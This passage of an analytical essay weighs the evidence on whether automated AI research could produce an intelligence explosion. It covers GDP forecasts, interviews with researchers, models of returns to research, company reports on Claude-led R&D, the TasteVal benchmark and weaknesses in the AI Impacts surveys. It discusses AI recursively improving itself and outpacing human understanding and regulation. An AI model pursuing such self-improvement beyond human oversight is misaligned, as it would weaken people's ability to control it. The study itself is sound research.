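Participants also forecast how fast US gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces, would grow after inflation. They first gave an overall forecast, then one for each scenario, assuming it came true. The table shows the median forecasts of average annual growth. Participants also gave a pessimistic forecast, which they thought growth had a 10% chance of falling below, and an optimistic one, which they thought it had a 10% chance of exceeding. The brackets show the medians of these two forecasts.

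| Group | Overall expectation, 2045–49 | Rapid scenario, 2025–29 | Rapid scenario, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% (1.0–7.0%) |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% (2.3–9.3%) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% (1.0–7.0%) |
| General public | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% (2.5–7.1%) |

The forecasts for the late 2040s are more revealing, because by then the economy would have had almost two decades to adjust to machines that surpass people at most tasks. Even so, the median economist expected slower growth in the rapid scenario than the United States had from 1951 to 1973, when it averaged 4.06%. The population grew faster in those years, so growth per person could still be higher in the rapid scenario.

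The economists most often attributed the modest figures to the slow spread of new technologies. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity measurably. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. In the rapid scenario, some thought that unrest or large numbers of people leaving work could slow growth. The median economist expected 55% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050 in that scenario, compared with about 62% in 2026. This suggests that the median economist pictured an economy that still relied heavily on human labour, which leaves more room for the bottlenecks that Thorstad describes.

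Forecasts vary widely around the medians. Karger and colleagues combined the economists' full ranges of uncertainty and found about a one-in-ten chance of growth above 8.4% a year in the late 2040s under the rapid scenario. Some AI experts forecast growth well above 10%. The published estimates that Karger and colleagues review differ even more. The economist Daron Acemoglu calculated that near-term AI adoption would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu gave roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly substitute for human labour.

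Karger and colleagues attributed most of the experts' disagreement about the long-run economy to differing views on what highly capable AI would do to it, and less to differing views on how soon such AI would arrive. The same pattern appeared in METR's pilot, where the gap between the two groups over extreme events persisted even when both assumed the same acceleration.

### Why 4% growth is not a test of a tenfold speed-up

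Growth of about 4% a year seems to fall far short of the tenfold speed-up in the AI Impacts questions. US GDP grew by about 2.4% a year over the five years to 2025, so 4% is 1.7 times the recent rate. A tenfold increase in that recent rate would be 24% a year.

| Annual growth | Compared with the recent rate | Time to double | Size after 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | The same | 29 years | 1.8 times |
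| 4% | 1.7 times | 18 years | 2.7 times |
| 24% | 10 times | 3.2 years | 217 times |

After 25 years, an economy growing at 24% a year would be about eighty times as large as one growing at 4%. It would also double fast enough to meet the four-year condition in Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff. None of the groups' median forecasts comes close to this growth rate, even in the rapid scenario.

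But GDP can grow without new technology when a country adds workers, machines and buildings. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is a closer measure of technological progress because it is the part of output growth that increases in labour and capital don't explain. US TFP grew by about 1% a year over the five years to 2025, and the median economist expected it to grow by 2.5% a year in the late 2040s under the rapid scenario. That is about two and a half times as fast, a somewhat larger speed-up than the one for GDP but still far below tenfold.

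TFP is an average over the whole economy, and a tenfold speed-up in part of it can produce a small rise in the average. Suppose that productivity grows by 1% a year everywhere, and AI then raises this to 10% a year in one sixth of the economy and changes nothing elsewhere. The new average is

(1/6 × 10%) + (5/6 × 1%) = 2.5%

which is exactly the median economist's forecast. An economist who gave this answer might therefore expect technology to advance ten times faster in software and drug design, but hardly at all in hairdressing and house building. The example is simplified, since the fast-improving sectors would probably become cheaper and make up a smaller share of spending, which would lower the average further. An AI researcher who thought mainly of science and computing could reasonably describe the same world as one with a dramatic rise in technological progress.

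Economic growth can also lag behind AI progress because inventions take time to spread. If laboratories made ten times as many discoveries in 2030, hospitals and factories might need many years to use them. This delay explains the low forecasts for 2025–29 better than it explains those for 2045–49.

AI could also improve much faster without a similar change in the economy. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between "narrow" and "broad" capabilities. AI systems might become very good at finding more efficient algorithms, and so at improving the next generation of AI, without becoming much better at most other economically valuable work. What METR calls effective compute could then rise sharply while GDP growth stayed near 4%, at least if effective compute were measured by performance on narrow tests. METR's own definition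 makes this less likely, because its imaginary panel judges models by their economic value.

The growth forecasts are good evidence that most economists don't expect output to double every few years, even with very capable AI. They are much weaker evidence about Good's loop, because none of these participants had to estimate how much AI progress would speed up once machines did the research.

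## Whether automated AI research would speed itself up

Good's loop depends on how the pace of AI progress changes once machines do the research. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, discussed this with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Hardly any rejected the idea that AI systems could improve AI systems, but most doubted that growth would be explosive. In several papers published since then, researchers try to settle the question with data.

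### Interviews with 25 researchers

Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 agreed to talk for 40 to 60 minutes. Seven worked at a frontier AI company, which in this study means OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, and four had left one. Nine were academics, and the remaining five worked at other companies or at nonprofits. The researchers found seven participants by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. They defined an intelligence explosion for participants as AI developing more advanced AI, faster and better each time, until the process no longer needed people.

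Only two participants clearly rejected the premise that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 of the 25 transcripts contain technical doubts about explosive growth. At least 14 participants therefore doubted explosive growth without clearly rejecting recursive improvement. The paper doesn't report how many participants expected an intelligence explosion, so its results can't be compared directly with the AI Impacts percentages. Twenty participants called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, but they may not all have expected an explosion. In 17 interviews, participants feared that regulation and human understanding would fall behind, which could also happen with steady progress.

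Opinions differed partly by employer. Most researchers at frontier companies saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvements. Academics' views varied more, and several expected major obstacles. But one company researcher expected slow and visible change, and one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student.

The participants had several explanations for the divide. A former company researcher said that people inside the companies had seen one objection after another turn out to be false. A PhD student said that academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Others pointed out that people who already believe in rapid progress tend to join the companies, and that companies that depend on investors have a reason to exaggerate. The divide is poor evidence about who is right, because it would look the same whether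 insiders knew more or the companies simply attracted believers.

Participants raised limited computing power in 11 interviews and limited data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected the ideas to be harder for machines. Two of the 25 thought that producing ideas would be easy but that telling good ones from bad ones would be difficult. A PhD student said that research ideas have a "long tail", meaning that most are mediocre and a few matter enormously, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell which are which.

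The sample also leans towards people who take the subject seriously. Many of the personal contacts came from a training programme in AI safety, which also funded the study. One author devised the categories alone, and Anthropic's AI system Claude sorted participants into the groups shown in the paper's charts.

### How much progress each doubling of research buys

Thorstad's point that discoveries get harder applies to AI research too. Developers can make some improvements only once, such as removing duplicated text from their training data or correcting a bad balance between model size and data. Current economic models express how quickly such gains run out as a single number, often written r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles.

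Suppose AI systems do all the research and the stock of chips never grows. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers. Progress accelerates when r is above 1, because each doubling of research more than doubles the number of researchers, and slows when r is below 1, because the number less than doubles. An r of 1 gives steady exponential growth, which corresponds to constant recalcitrance in Bostrom's equation.

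Let A stand for software efficiency and E for the total research effort so far. Then A = E^r, and because the chips are fixed, E increases at a rate proportional to A. The percentage growth rate of A is therefore proportional to A^(1−1/r), and each doubling of efficiency multiplies that rate by 2^(1−1/r). The table uses invented numbers and assumes that the first doubling of efficiency takes twelve months.

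| r | Length of the second doubling | Time until progress is ten times faster | Doublings of efficiency by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | Never | – |
| 1 | 12 months | Never | – |
| 1.07 | 11.5 months | 20 years | 51 |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 8 years | 20 |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 3 years | 6.6 |
| 4 | 7.1 months | 2.2 years | 4.4 |

An r just above 1 technically produces an explosion, but a very slow one. At 1.07, software would have to become about two quadrillion times more efficient before progress was ten times faster, and efficiency could easily reach some limit first. A faster start would shorten every time in the table. If automation initially cut the doubling time to three months, the case with r = 2 would take about nine months. The table also assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much useful work. If they duplicate one another's efforts, the acceleration is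 weaker.

Economists estimate r by comparing how fast efficiency and research inputs have grown. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, assume that both have roughly tripled each year. Efficiency then doubles each time inputs double, so r is 1.

The best-known estimate is in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* by Eth and Davidson (2025). They assume AI has fully automated AI research and ask whether progress would then accelerate. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) lists their range beside a new estimate and those of Davidson and Houlden (2025), Erdil and colleagues (2024), and Ho and Whitfill (2025).

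| Estimate | Based on | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of AI | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

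Most of the central values are above 1, so diminishing returns don't obviously stop the loop. But four of the six ranges include values both above and below 1, and the case for an explosion depends on whether the true value is above 1. The estimates may also be too high for a world in which only the software improves, because they come from years when companies kept buying more chips.

Even if r is above 1 now, it may not stay there. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI improves some parts of the software much faster than others. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing power, and AI reduces the amount one of them needs to almost nothing. The whole system becomes at most twice as efficient, and progress stalls until AI can also improve the other process. They expect the largest gains where checking an answer takes few resources, as when developers make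 a finished model run faster, and smaller gains in designing new model architectures, where checking takes more.

### Better machines or more of them

The calculation above treats research as a quantity of labour, so it implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much work each chip does on those tasks.

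In this model, a software explosion requires AI's efficiency and capability to both improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly, but research is still limited by how fast people do the rest. If only capability improves, AI can attempt more kinds of task, but the same chips have to cover all of them, so the supply of research labour hardly grows.

How long people remain a bottleneck depends on whether more of one task can make up for less of another. The model puts an upper limit on research output, which applies even when AI labour is unlimited:

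Human team's output × (1 / share of tasks only people can do)^(1/(1−σ))

Here σ measures how easily tasks replace one another, with 0 meaning that they can't. If people have to do 10% of the tasks, output can rise at most tenfold when σ is 0, and at most about 370-fold at Tadepalli's baseline of 0.61. An interviewee who thinks that machines will never choose good research projects, and that nothing else can make up for a bad choice, is in effect assuming a σ near 0.

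Tadepalli measures capability with METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. Tadepalli also infers from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The resulting return for capability is 3.45, well above the required 1, while the return for efficiency is 1.07, only just above it.

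The figure for capability is probably less reliable than it looks. Tadepalli assumes that the time a task takes a person is a good measure of how hard it is for AI. But a senior researcher's one-hour choice between two projects could be harder to automate than a week of programming. The 60% figure also comes from 96 test tasks, which may not resemble the work inside an AI company.

To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew each input at random from a plausible range, 200,000 times. Capability and efficiency both improved fast enough in 49% of the draws, only capability did in 37%, only efficiency did in 7%, and neither did in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns that the 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. Its similarity to the near-even odds that AI Impacts' respondents gave the explosion argument is a coincidence.

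Almost half of the uncertainty in the result comes from how fast efficiency is improving. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth led to an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Existing estimates of this growth differ by a factor of ten or more. One set of retraining experiments gives only about 9% a year (0.09 in logarithmic units) for gains that don't depend on a model's size. The falling price of running models of a fixed ability gives slightly more than a threefold gain each year (1.17 in logarithmic units).

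### Computing power and slow experiments

The objection that came up most often in the interviews was that an automated researcher needs chips to test its ideas as well as to think. Tadepalli's model includes only the chips used for thinking.

Experiments use a great deal of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into training that did not directly produce a released model. If every researcher needs a fixed amount of computing power for experiments, a thousand extra researchers will mostly wait for it. But if good researchers can learn more from each experiment, or predict the result without running it, adding researchers will still help.

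Nobody has established which description is more accurate. Whitfill and Wu (2025) used changes in the relative cost of staff and computing power to estimate how well one can replace the other. Cunningham and colleagues call those results inconclusive. Better algorithms let researchers run some experiments with less computing power, but researchers may have to test new ideas on models nearly as large as the ones they plan to build, and those models keep growing.

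A related difficulty is that many past improvements worked best on large models. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) retrained older systems with and without particular innovations. Their results account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. According to Tadepalli, a factor of about 2,700 came from changes whose value depends on scale, which leaves a factor of about 2.6 for everything else. If the supply of chips stopped growing, automated researchers might discover better algorithms that required more computing power than anyone had.

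Cunningham and colleagues suggest a less pessimistic explanation. Companies expected to have more computing power every year, so their researchers had reason to look for methods that suited large systems. With a fixed stock of chips, they might look for and find different ones. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it on the scale that an intelligence explosion would require.

The stock of chips can also grow. More capable AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, and these help produce more capable AI. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop can add enough to sustain an acceleration even when better software alone falls short. They expect the loop to be slower because it requires building data centres. Local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

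Data may be a smaller obstacle than some interviewees thought. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report on the route to superintelligence written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, suggests that AI systems could learn from data they generate by acting in simulations and in the real world. The report adds that the automation of AI research has only just begun, so nobody knows when any obstacle will start to slow it.

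### Is the loop already strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether recent progress already meets the condition for what they call a self-sustaining acceleration. This means that AI progress would keep speeding up without any growth in staff or computing power from outside. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

Return to research × research gain from capability × capability gain from efficiency > 1

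The paper sets r, the return to research, at 1. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many AI tests. Making software ten times more efficient adds about 15 points on this index, or 6.5 points per unit of natural logarithm, the scale used in the equation. The condition therefore holds if a one-point improvement in a company's AI system increases the amount of research the company gets done by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

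For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. The loop would sustain itself if switching Anthropic's staff from the older model to the newer one were enough to make its research 15% more productive.

There is almost no direct evidence on this gain, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly. They start in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its programming tool, Claude Code. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made programmers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

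Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, even if they use the fourfold gain that employees estimated, which they think is very likely too high. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be only about 4% per point. Research also needs computing power, so making staff more productive doesn't speed it up by the same amount.

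But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest improvements may have been worth more. Cunningham and colleagues point out that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2, neither of which was much use for research. This is their main reason for thinking the loop is getting stronger, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

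The conclusion also depends heavily on r. Cunningham and colleagues list an estimate that efficiency across all stages of AI development improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that is right and research inputs still triple each year, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to roughly 7% per point, so a gain of 9% would be enough. With an estimate of 2.5-fold a year for the initial training of large models, the threshold rises to about 18%. The finding that the loop is too weak is therefore much less certain than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests.

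### What the companies report about themselves

Much of the evidence for a strengthening loop comes from AI companies, and outsiders can't check most of it. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, because AI makes long programs easy to write. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by AI systems for internal programming had grown a hundredfold in six months. That shows how much more the company uses these systems, but not how much faster its research goes.

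Anthropic has also compared Claude's research decisions with those of its staff. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, while Claude models released in 2025 did so half the time. This comparison addresses the doubts about judgement raised in the interviews more directly, but Anthropic chose the cases and ran the comparison itself.

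A newer measure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for Understanding the Pace of AI Development Inside Frontier Labs* (Favaro and Wright, 2026), published in September. According to Tadepalli, the company divided its research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by staff time, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic says Claude "led" 26% of this work in August 2026, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. The company used its own models for the ratings. It published only totals, so other researchers can't check the individual tasks.

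The share of work that Claude leads rose very quickly, from 1% to 26% in six months, but this share doesn't measure how much faster research gets done. Suppose that the tasks Claude leads now take no time, and the staff spend all the time they save on the other 74%. If the mix of tasks stays the same, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast as before. Claude also helps with tasks it doesn't lead, so the total gain could be larger. The last part of the work matters so much because, by the same arithmetic, the limit would rise from tenfold at 90% to a hundredfold at 99%.

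In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028. His forecast is for full automation, after which progress could still slow down if r were below 1 or experiments took too long.

### Measuring research judgement

One interviewee, a researcher at a large technology company, said he would take an explosion more seriously if models got better at judging research ideas in fields they had not trained on. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) has since measured a closely related skill called experimental taste, the ability to design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them.

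Jaffe and Sherburn gave AI models eight new research problems, such as choosing good training data for a small language model. The model under test only proposed experiments and interpreted the results. A second AI system, the same one in every test, wrote the code and ran it. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one high-end Nvidia chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and the best human attempt served as the standard.

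The main measure is how much computing power a model needs to match the expert. A model that reaches the expert's score in 20 hours, when the expert took 40, has a multiplier of 2. If chips for experiments are the bottleneck, the ability to match the expert with less computing power could ease it, because doubling the multiplier has the same effect on these problems as doubling the chip's speed.

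GPT-4, released in 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached 2.3, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months before December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

This looks like strong evidence against the view that machines lack research judgement, but final scores in the same experiment show much less dramatic progress. Jaffe and Sherburn found that these scores, which ignore how much computing power each attempt used, have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant acceleration. So recent models reach a good answer much sooner than earlier ones did, but the quality of their best answers has kept rising at the same pace.

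Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system check 540 of the models' chosen solutions against the published literature, and it found no entirely new component in any of them. The better models mostly combined known methods. The human experts didn't invent anything new either. About 72% of their solutions were combinations of known methods, 20% were standard recipes with adjusted settings, and 8% changed a known method substantially. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for a breakthrough, so the test can't show whether AI could produce one.

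Some weaknesses were specific to the models. In the best human attempts, the experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by roughly half. With only four problems, that drop could be due to chance, but frontier research seldom comes with a clear score, so the normal version of the test probably overstates the models' research ability. The test also supplies the problem, and choosing the problem is a large part of what the interviewees meant by judgement.

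However, an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert, so developers could spend much more on each attempt. When Claude Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking while its experiments ran, its multiplier rose by a factor of about 1.4 and its cost rose by 53%, though the result was not statistically significant. If extra thinking reliably has this effect, a company could partly make up for a shortage of chips for experiments by giving its AI models more time to think.

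Jaffe and Sherburn also worked out what their results would mean for Cunningham and colleagues' condition. Since December 2025 the multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on the capabilities index, a gain of about 0.151 per point in logarithmic units. Cunningham and colleagues had estimated separately that each point makes AI researchers between 0.15 and 0.3 more productive for the same amount of computing. How much research as a whole gains from one point then depends on how a company divides its budget:

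Gain per point = (share spent on experiments × 0.151) + (share spent on AI researchers × 0.15 to 0.3)

Money spent on human researchers contributes nothing in this equation. With a middling value of 0.25 for AI researchers, the gain is about 0.20 if a company employs no human researchers and divides its budget equally between experiments and AI researchers. That is above the threshold of 0.154. If the company instead spends a third each on human researchers, experiments and AI researchers, the gain is about 0.13, and the loop is too weak to speed itself up.

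These figures, which Jaffe and Sherburn call naive extrapolations, assume that judgement improves as fast in large-scale research as it did on eight small problems, and that the recent trend continues. Under those assumptions, with 0.25 for AI researchers and the rest of the budget split equally, people's share of research spending would have to fall below about 23% before the loop could sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a frontier model.

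## How far the survey answers can be trusted

Direct measurements can't yet settle whether automated AI research would speed itself up, so researchers' opinions remain part of the evidence. Those opinions depend heavily on how the question is worded. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts got dates 69 years apart from differently worded questions about what looks like the same event.

### Tasks and occupations

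AI Impacts asked 1,714 people when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is its definition of HLMI. It asked another 774 the same question about every occupation, which it calls full automation of labour. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for full automation. The two dates should be close, because an occupation is made up of tasks and machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, but every round of the survey has had a gap like this.

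| Round | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2024 dates come from Portfolio.hu.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but suggest several possibilities. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to give dates for automating the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made automating all of them seem harder. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have thought that full automation meant companies had actually replaced their workers.

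AI Impacts told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", but someone hurrying through a fifteen-minute survey could easily have missed that instruction and answered about adoption instead. Professional analysts have made the same mistake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models, says that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability.

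### Asking for years or for probabilities

AI Impacts also asked about HLMI in two formats. Half the respondents gave the number of years until HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The other half gave the probability that it would exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. The forecast reached 50% after 17 years in the first format and after 34 years in the second. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight.

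This matters for the intelligence explosion because AI Impacts asks about superintelligence and faster technological progress only in the second format, with fixed periods of two and thirty years after HLMI. If the format has the same effect on these questions, the published medians imply a wait twice as long as the other format would.

A rough calculation, which is not AI Impacts' own, shows how much difference that could make. The median chance of vastly superior machines is 10% after two years and 60% after thirty. If machines that are not yet vastly superior have the same chance of becoming so in each year after the second, that chance must be about 2.9% to fit both medians. Halving every waiting time would then raise the two-year figure to about 15% and the thirty-year figure to about 83%. A format effect of this size would therefore matter, but the two-year probability would still be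 low.

Answers about small probabilities can also be inconsistent. In 2023, AI Impacts asked one group of respondents for the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, and another for the chance that people's inability to control AI would cause such an outcome. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Yet the median answer was 10% for the second and 5% for the first. A twofold difference between small probabilities may therefore mean very little.

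Some researchers suspect a much larger error. In a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, college graduates gave estimates of extinction risk from AI that were nearly six orders of magnitude lower after seeing examples of very unlikely events, such as dying from a lightning strike. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies that someone who means 0.0001% would probably enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. She adds that respondents who have thought a lot about the social effects of such machines give similar or somewhat higher numbers. Her reply is a good defence of the 10% median for superintelligence but a weaker defence of the lowest answers, since a quarter of respondents in 2016 gave 1% or less and some of them may have meant far less.

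### Dates that moved and medians that didn't

Framing can't explain why the forecast date of HLMI moved closer, because AI Impacts kept the same wording and both question formats. Respondents in 2016 put a 50% chance of HLMI 45 years away, and those in 2024 put it 18 years away. Most of the change came between 2022 and 2023, and the wider choice of venues in 2023 doesn't seem to explain it. Even the format that produced longer forecasts gave 34 years in 2023, less than the 37 years for both formats combined in 2022.

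The answers about an explosion hardly changed from 2016 to 2023, although ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared in between. One explanation is that those systems gave researchers new evidence about how soon machines might match people, but little about what machines would do afterwards. Another is that many respondents had no worked-out view and chose a number that commonly stands for "unlikely", such as 10%. Either would keep the median steady. The steady median shows that similar groups of people answer the question in the same way, but it isn't evidence that their answer is correct.

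### Who replies

Response rates of 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024 are ordinary for a survey of this kind. According to AI Impacts, an analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but about 10% is normal when more than 20,000 people are invited. A recent survey of AI researchers with a similar design had a response rate of 4%. A low response rate biases the results only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't.

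AI Impacts tried to prevent selection bias by offering most people $50 and describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, but 95% of those who answered at least one reached the end. This means few of them can have quit because they disliked a question.

AI Impacts also looked at respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These people are unlikely to have taken part because of strong views. Their median probability of extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, the same as for all respondents, which is good evidence that people with strong worries about AI didn't produce that result. However, AI Impacts describes this check only for the extinction question, and a different group may have been keen to answer the questions about an intelligence explosion.

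The published answers give a rough idea of how strong such a bias would have to be to change the median answer. In 2023, 29% of respondents leaned towards the explosion argument, 24% gave it about even odds and 47% leaned against it. If people who favoured the argument were 26% more likely to reply than everyone else, correcting for this would reduce their weight from 29 to 23 and put the median on the border between "about even" and "unlikely". The true median would be "likely" only if people who doubted the argument had been more than nine times as likely to reply as everyone else.

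A 26% difference in response rates is plausible. AI Impacts found that women replied at about 66% of the average rate, and people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates at 84%. These figures show that response rates can vary this much, though they compare demographic groups rather than people with different opinions. The "about even chance" median is therefore fragile, and the most likely correction would lower it.

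The 10% median for superintelligence within two years is more reliable. A quarter of respondents in 2016 gave 25% or more, and a quarter gave 1% or less. The true median could be as high as 25% only if people in the first group were at most a third as likely to reply as everyone else, and as low as 1% only if the same was true of the second group. Unless the bias was that strong, the true median was between 1% and 25%.

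Selection can be much stronger when people know the topic in advance, which is why AI Impacts keeps its invitations vague. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to a version of AI Impacts' extinction question from the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event, their median answer was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among AI Impacts' respondents. Part of the difference has other causes, since the audience were not AI researchers, chose from bands, saw slightly different wording, and answered more than two years later.

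### People the survey doesn't reach

Field and colleagues found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies. AI Impacts' surveys probably underrepresent these company researchers, so if the same divide exists more widely, including more of them would raise the estimated odds of an intelligence explosion.

The size of this effect is unclear. The Forecasting Research Institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists in the first three waves of its LEAP panel. It found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, or 7.8%, when chance alone would produce about 5%. But only 20 of the panel's 76 industry members worked at one of five leading AI companies, so the comparisons could have missed a difference specific to those companies.

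Some people declined to take the survey because of its questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey and chose not to answer it, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He objected that many questions were written from the perspective of people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe, and that some required respondents to assume HLMI would be built. The explosion questions about superintelligence and faster technological progress require that assumption. A person can answer a conditional question without believing the condition, but those who find HLMI absurd have good reason to decline, and their absence makes the sample more favourable to the idea. AI Impacts later asked non-respondents for their reasons. Two of the twelve who replied wanted to avoid consequences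 they expected from such research, but twelve replies are too few to show how common that reason is.

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the survey. He complained that it encouraged speculation about extinction without naming a mechanism, and left the abilities of the imagined AI unclear. His complaint applies less to the question about the explosion argument, which does describe a mechanism, than to the question about machines "vastly better" than people, where respondents had to decide how much better that was.

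Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the AI Impacts survey because she doesn't generally do extra work for strangers who email her. She suspected that other busy senior people hadn't taken part for the same reason, and noted that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to estimates of extremely bad outcomes, but they couldn't tell how leaving out the ethics conferences affected the results without inviting different people.

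Other critics told Scientific American that AI Impacts takes money from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Grace replied that people ought to know whether AI researchers consider the risk real, and that she had written a leading piece against the case that AI threatens extinction. She has since added that this kind of funding is easy to get, so AI Impacts has little reason to please anyone. The funders can't have dictated the answers of 2,778 respondents, but their interests may well have influenced which questions AI Impacts chose to ask.

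### Scoring the forecasts that events have overtaken

Even a perfectly representative survey could be wrong, because AI researchers are not trained forecasters. Grace and colleagues note that experts in other fields have often predicted badly. Dietterich doubts that most respondents analyze the questions carefully before they answer, and AI Impacts doesn't ask them to justify their numbers. Checking old forecasts against what happened would help, but Sarma and colleagues observe that too few forecasts about artificial general intelligence have resolved to make this possible.

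A few narrower forecasts can now be checked against results. On the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro, for example, AI was about five years ahead of the median forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts.

Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave AI a 50% chance of being able to prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals by 2045. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* along with 722 papers written by an unreleased model (cited in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, 2026). Many of the papers include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. AI Impacts counts a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could manage it within a year, so a single laboratory's success is enough.

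If some of these papers meet the standard of a top journal, which is still unverified, AI passed this milestone about 19 years before the forecast date. OpenAI says the results without formal proofs could contain errors. A formal proof shows that a theorem is true, but referees also judge whether it is new and interesting.

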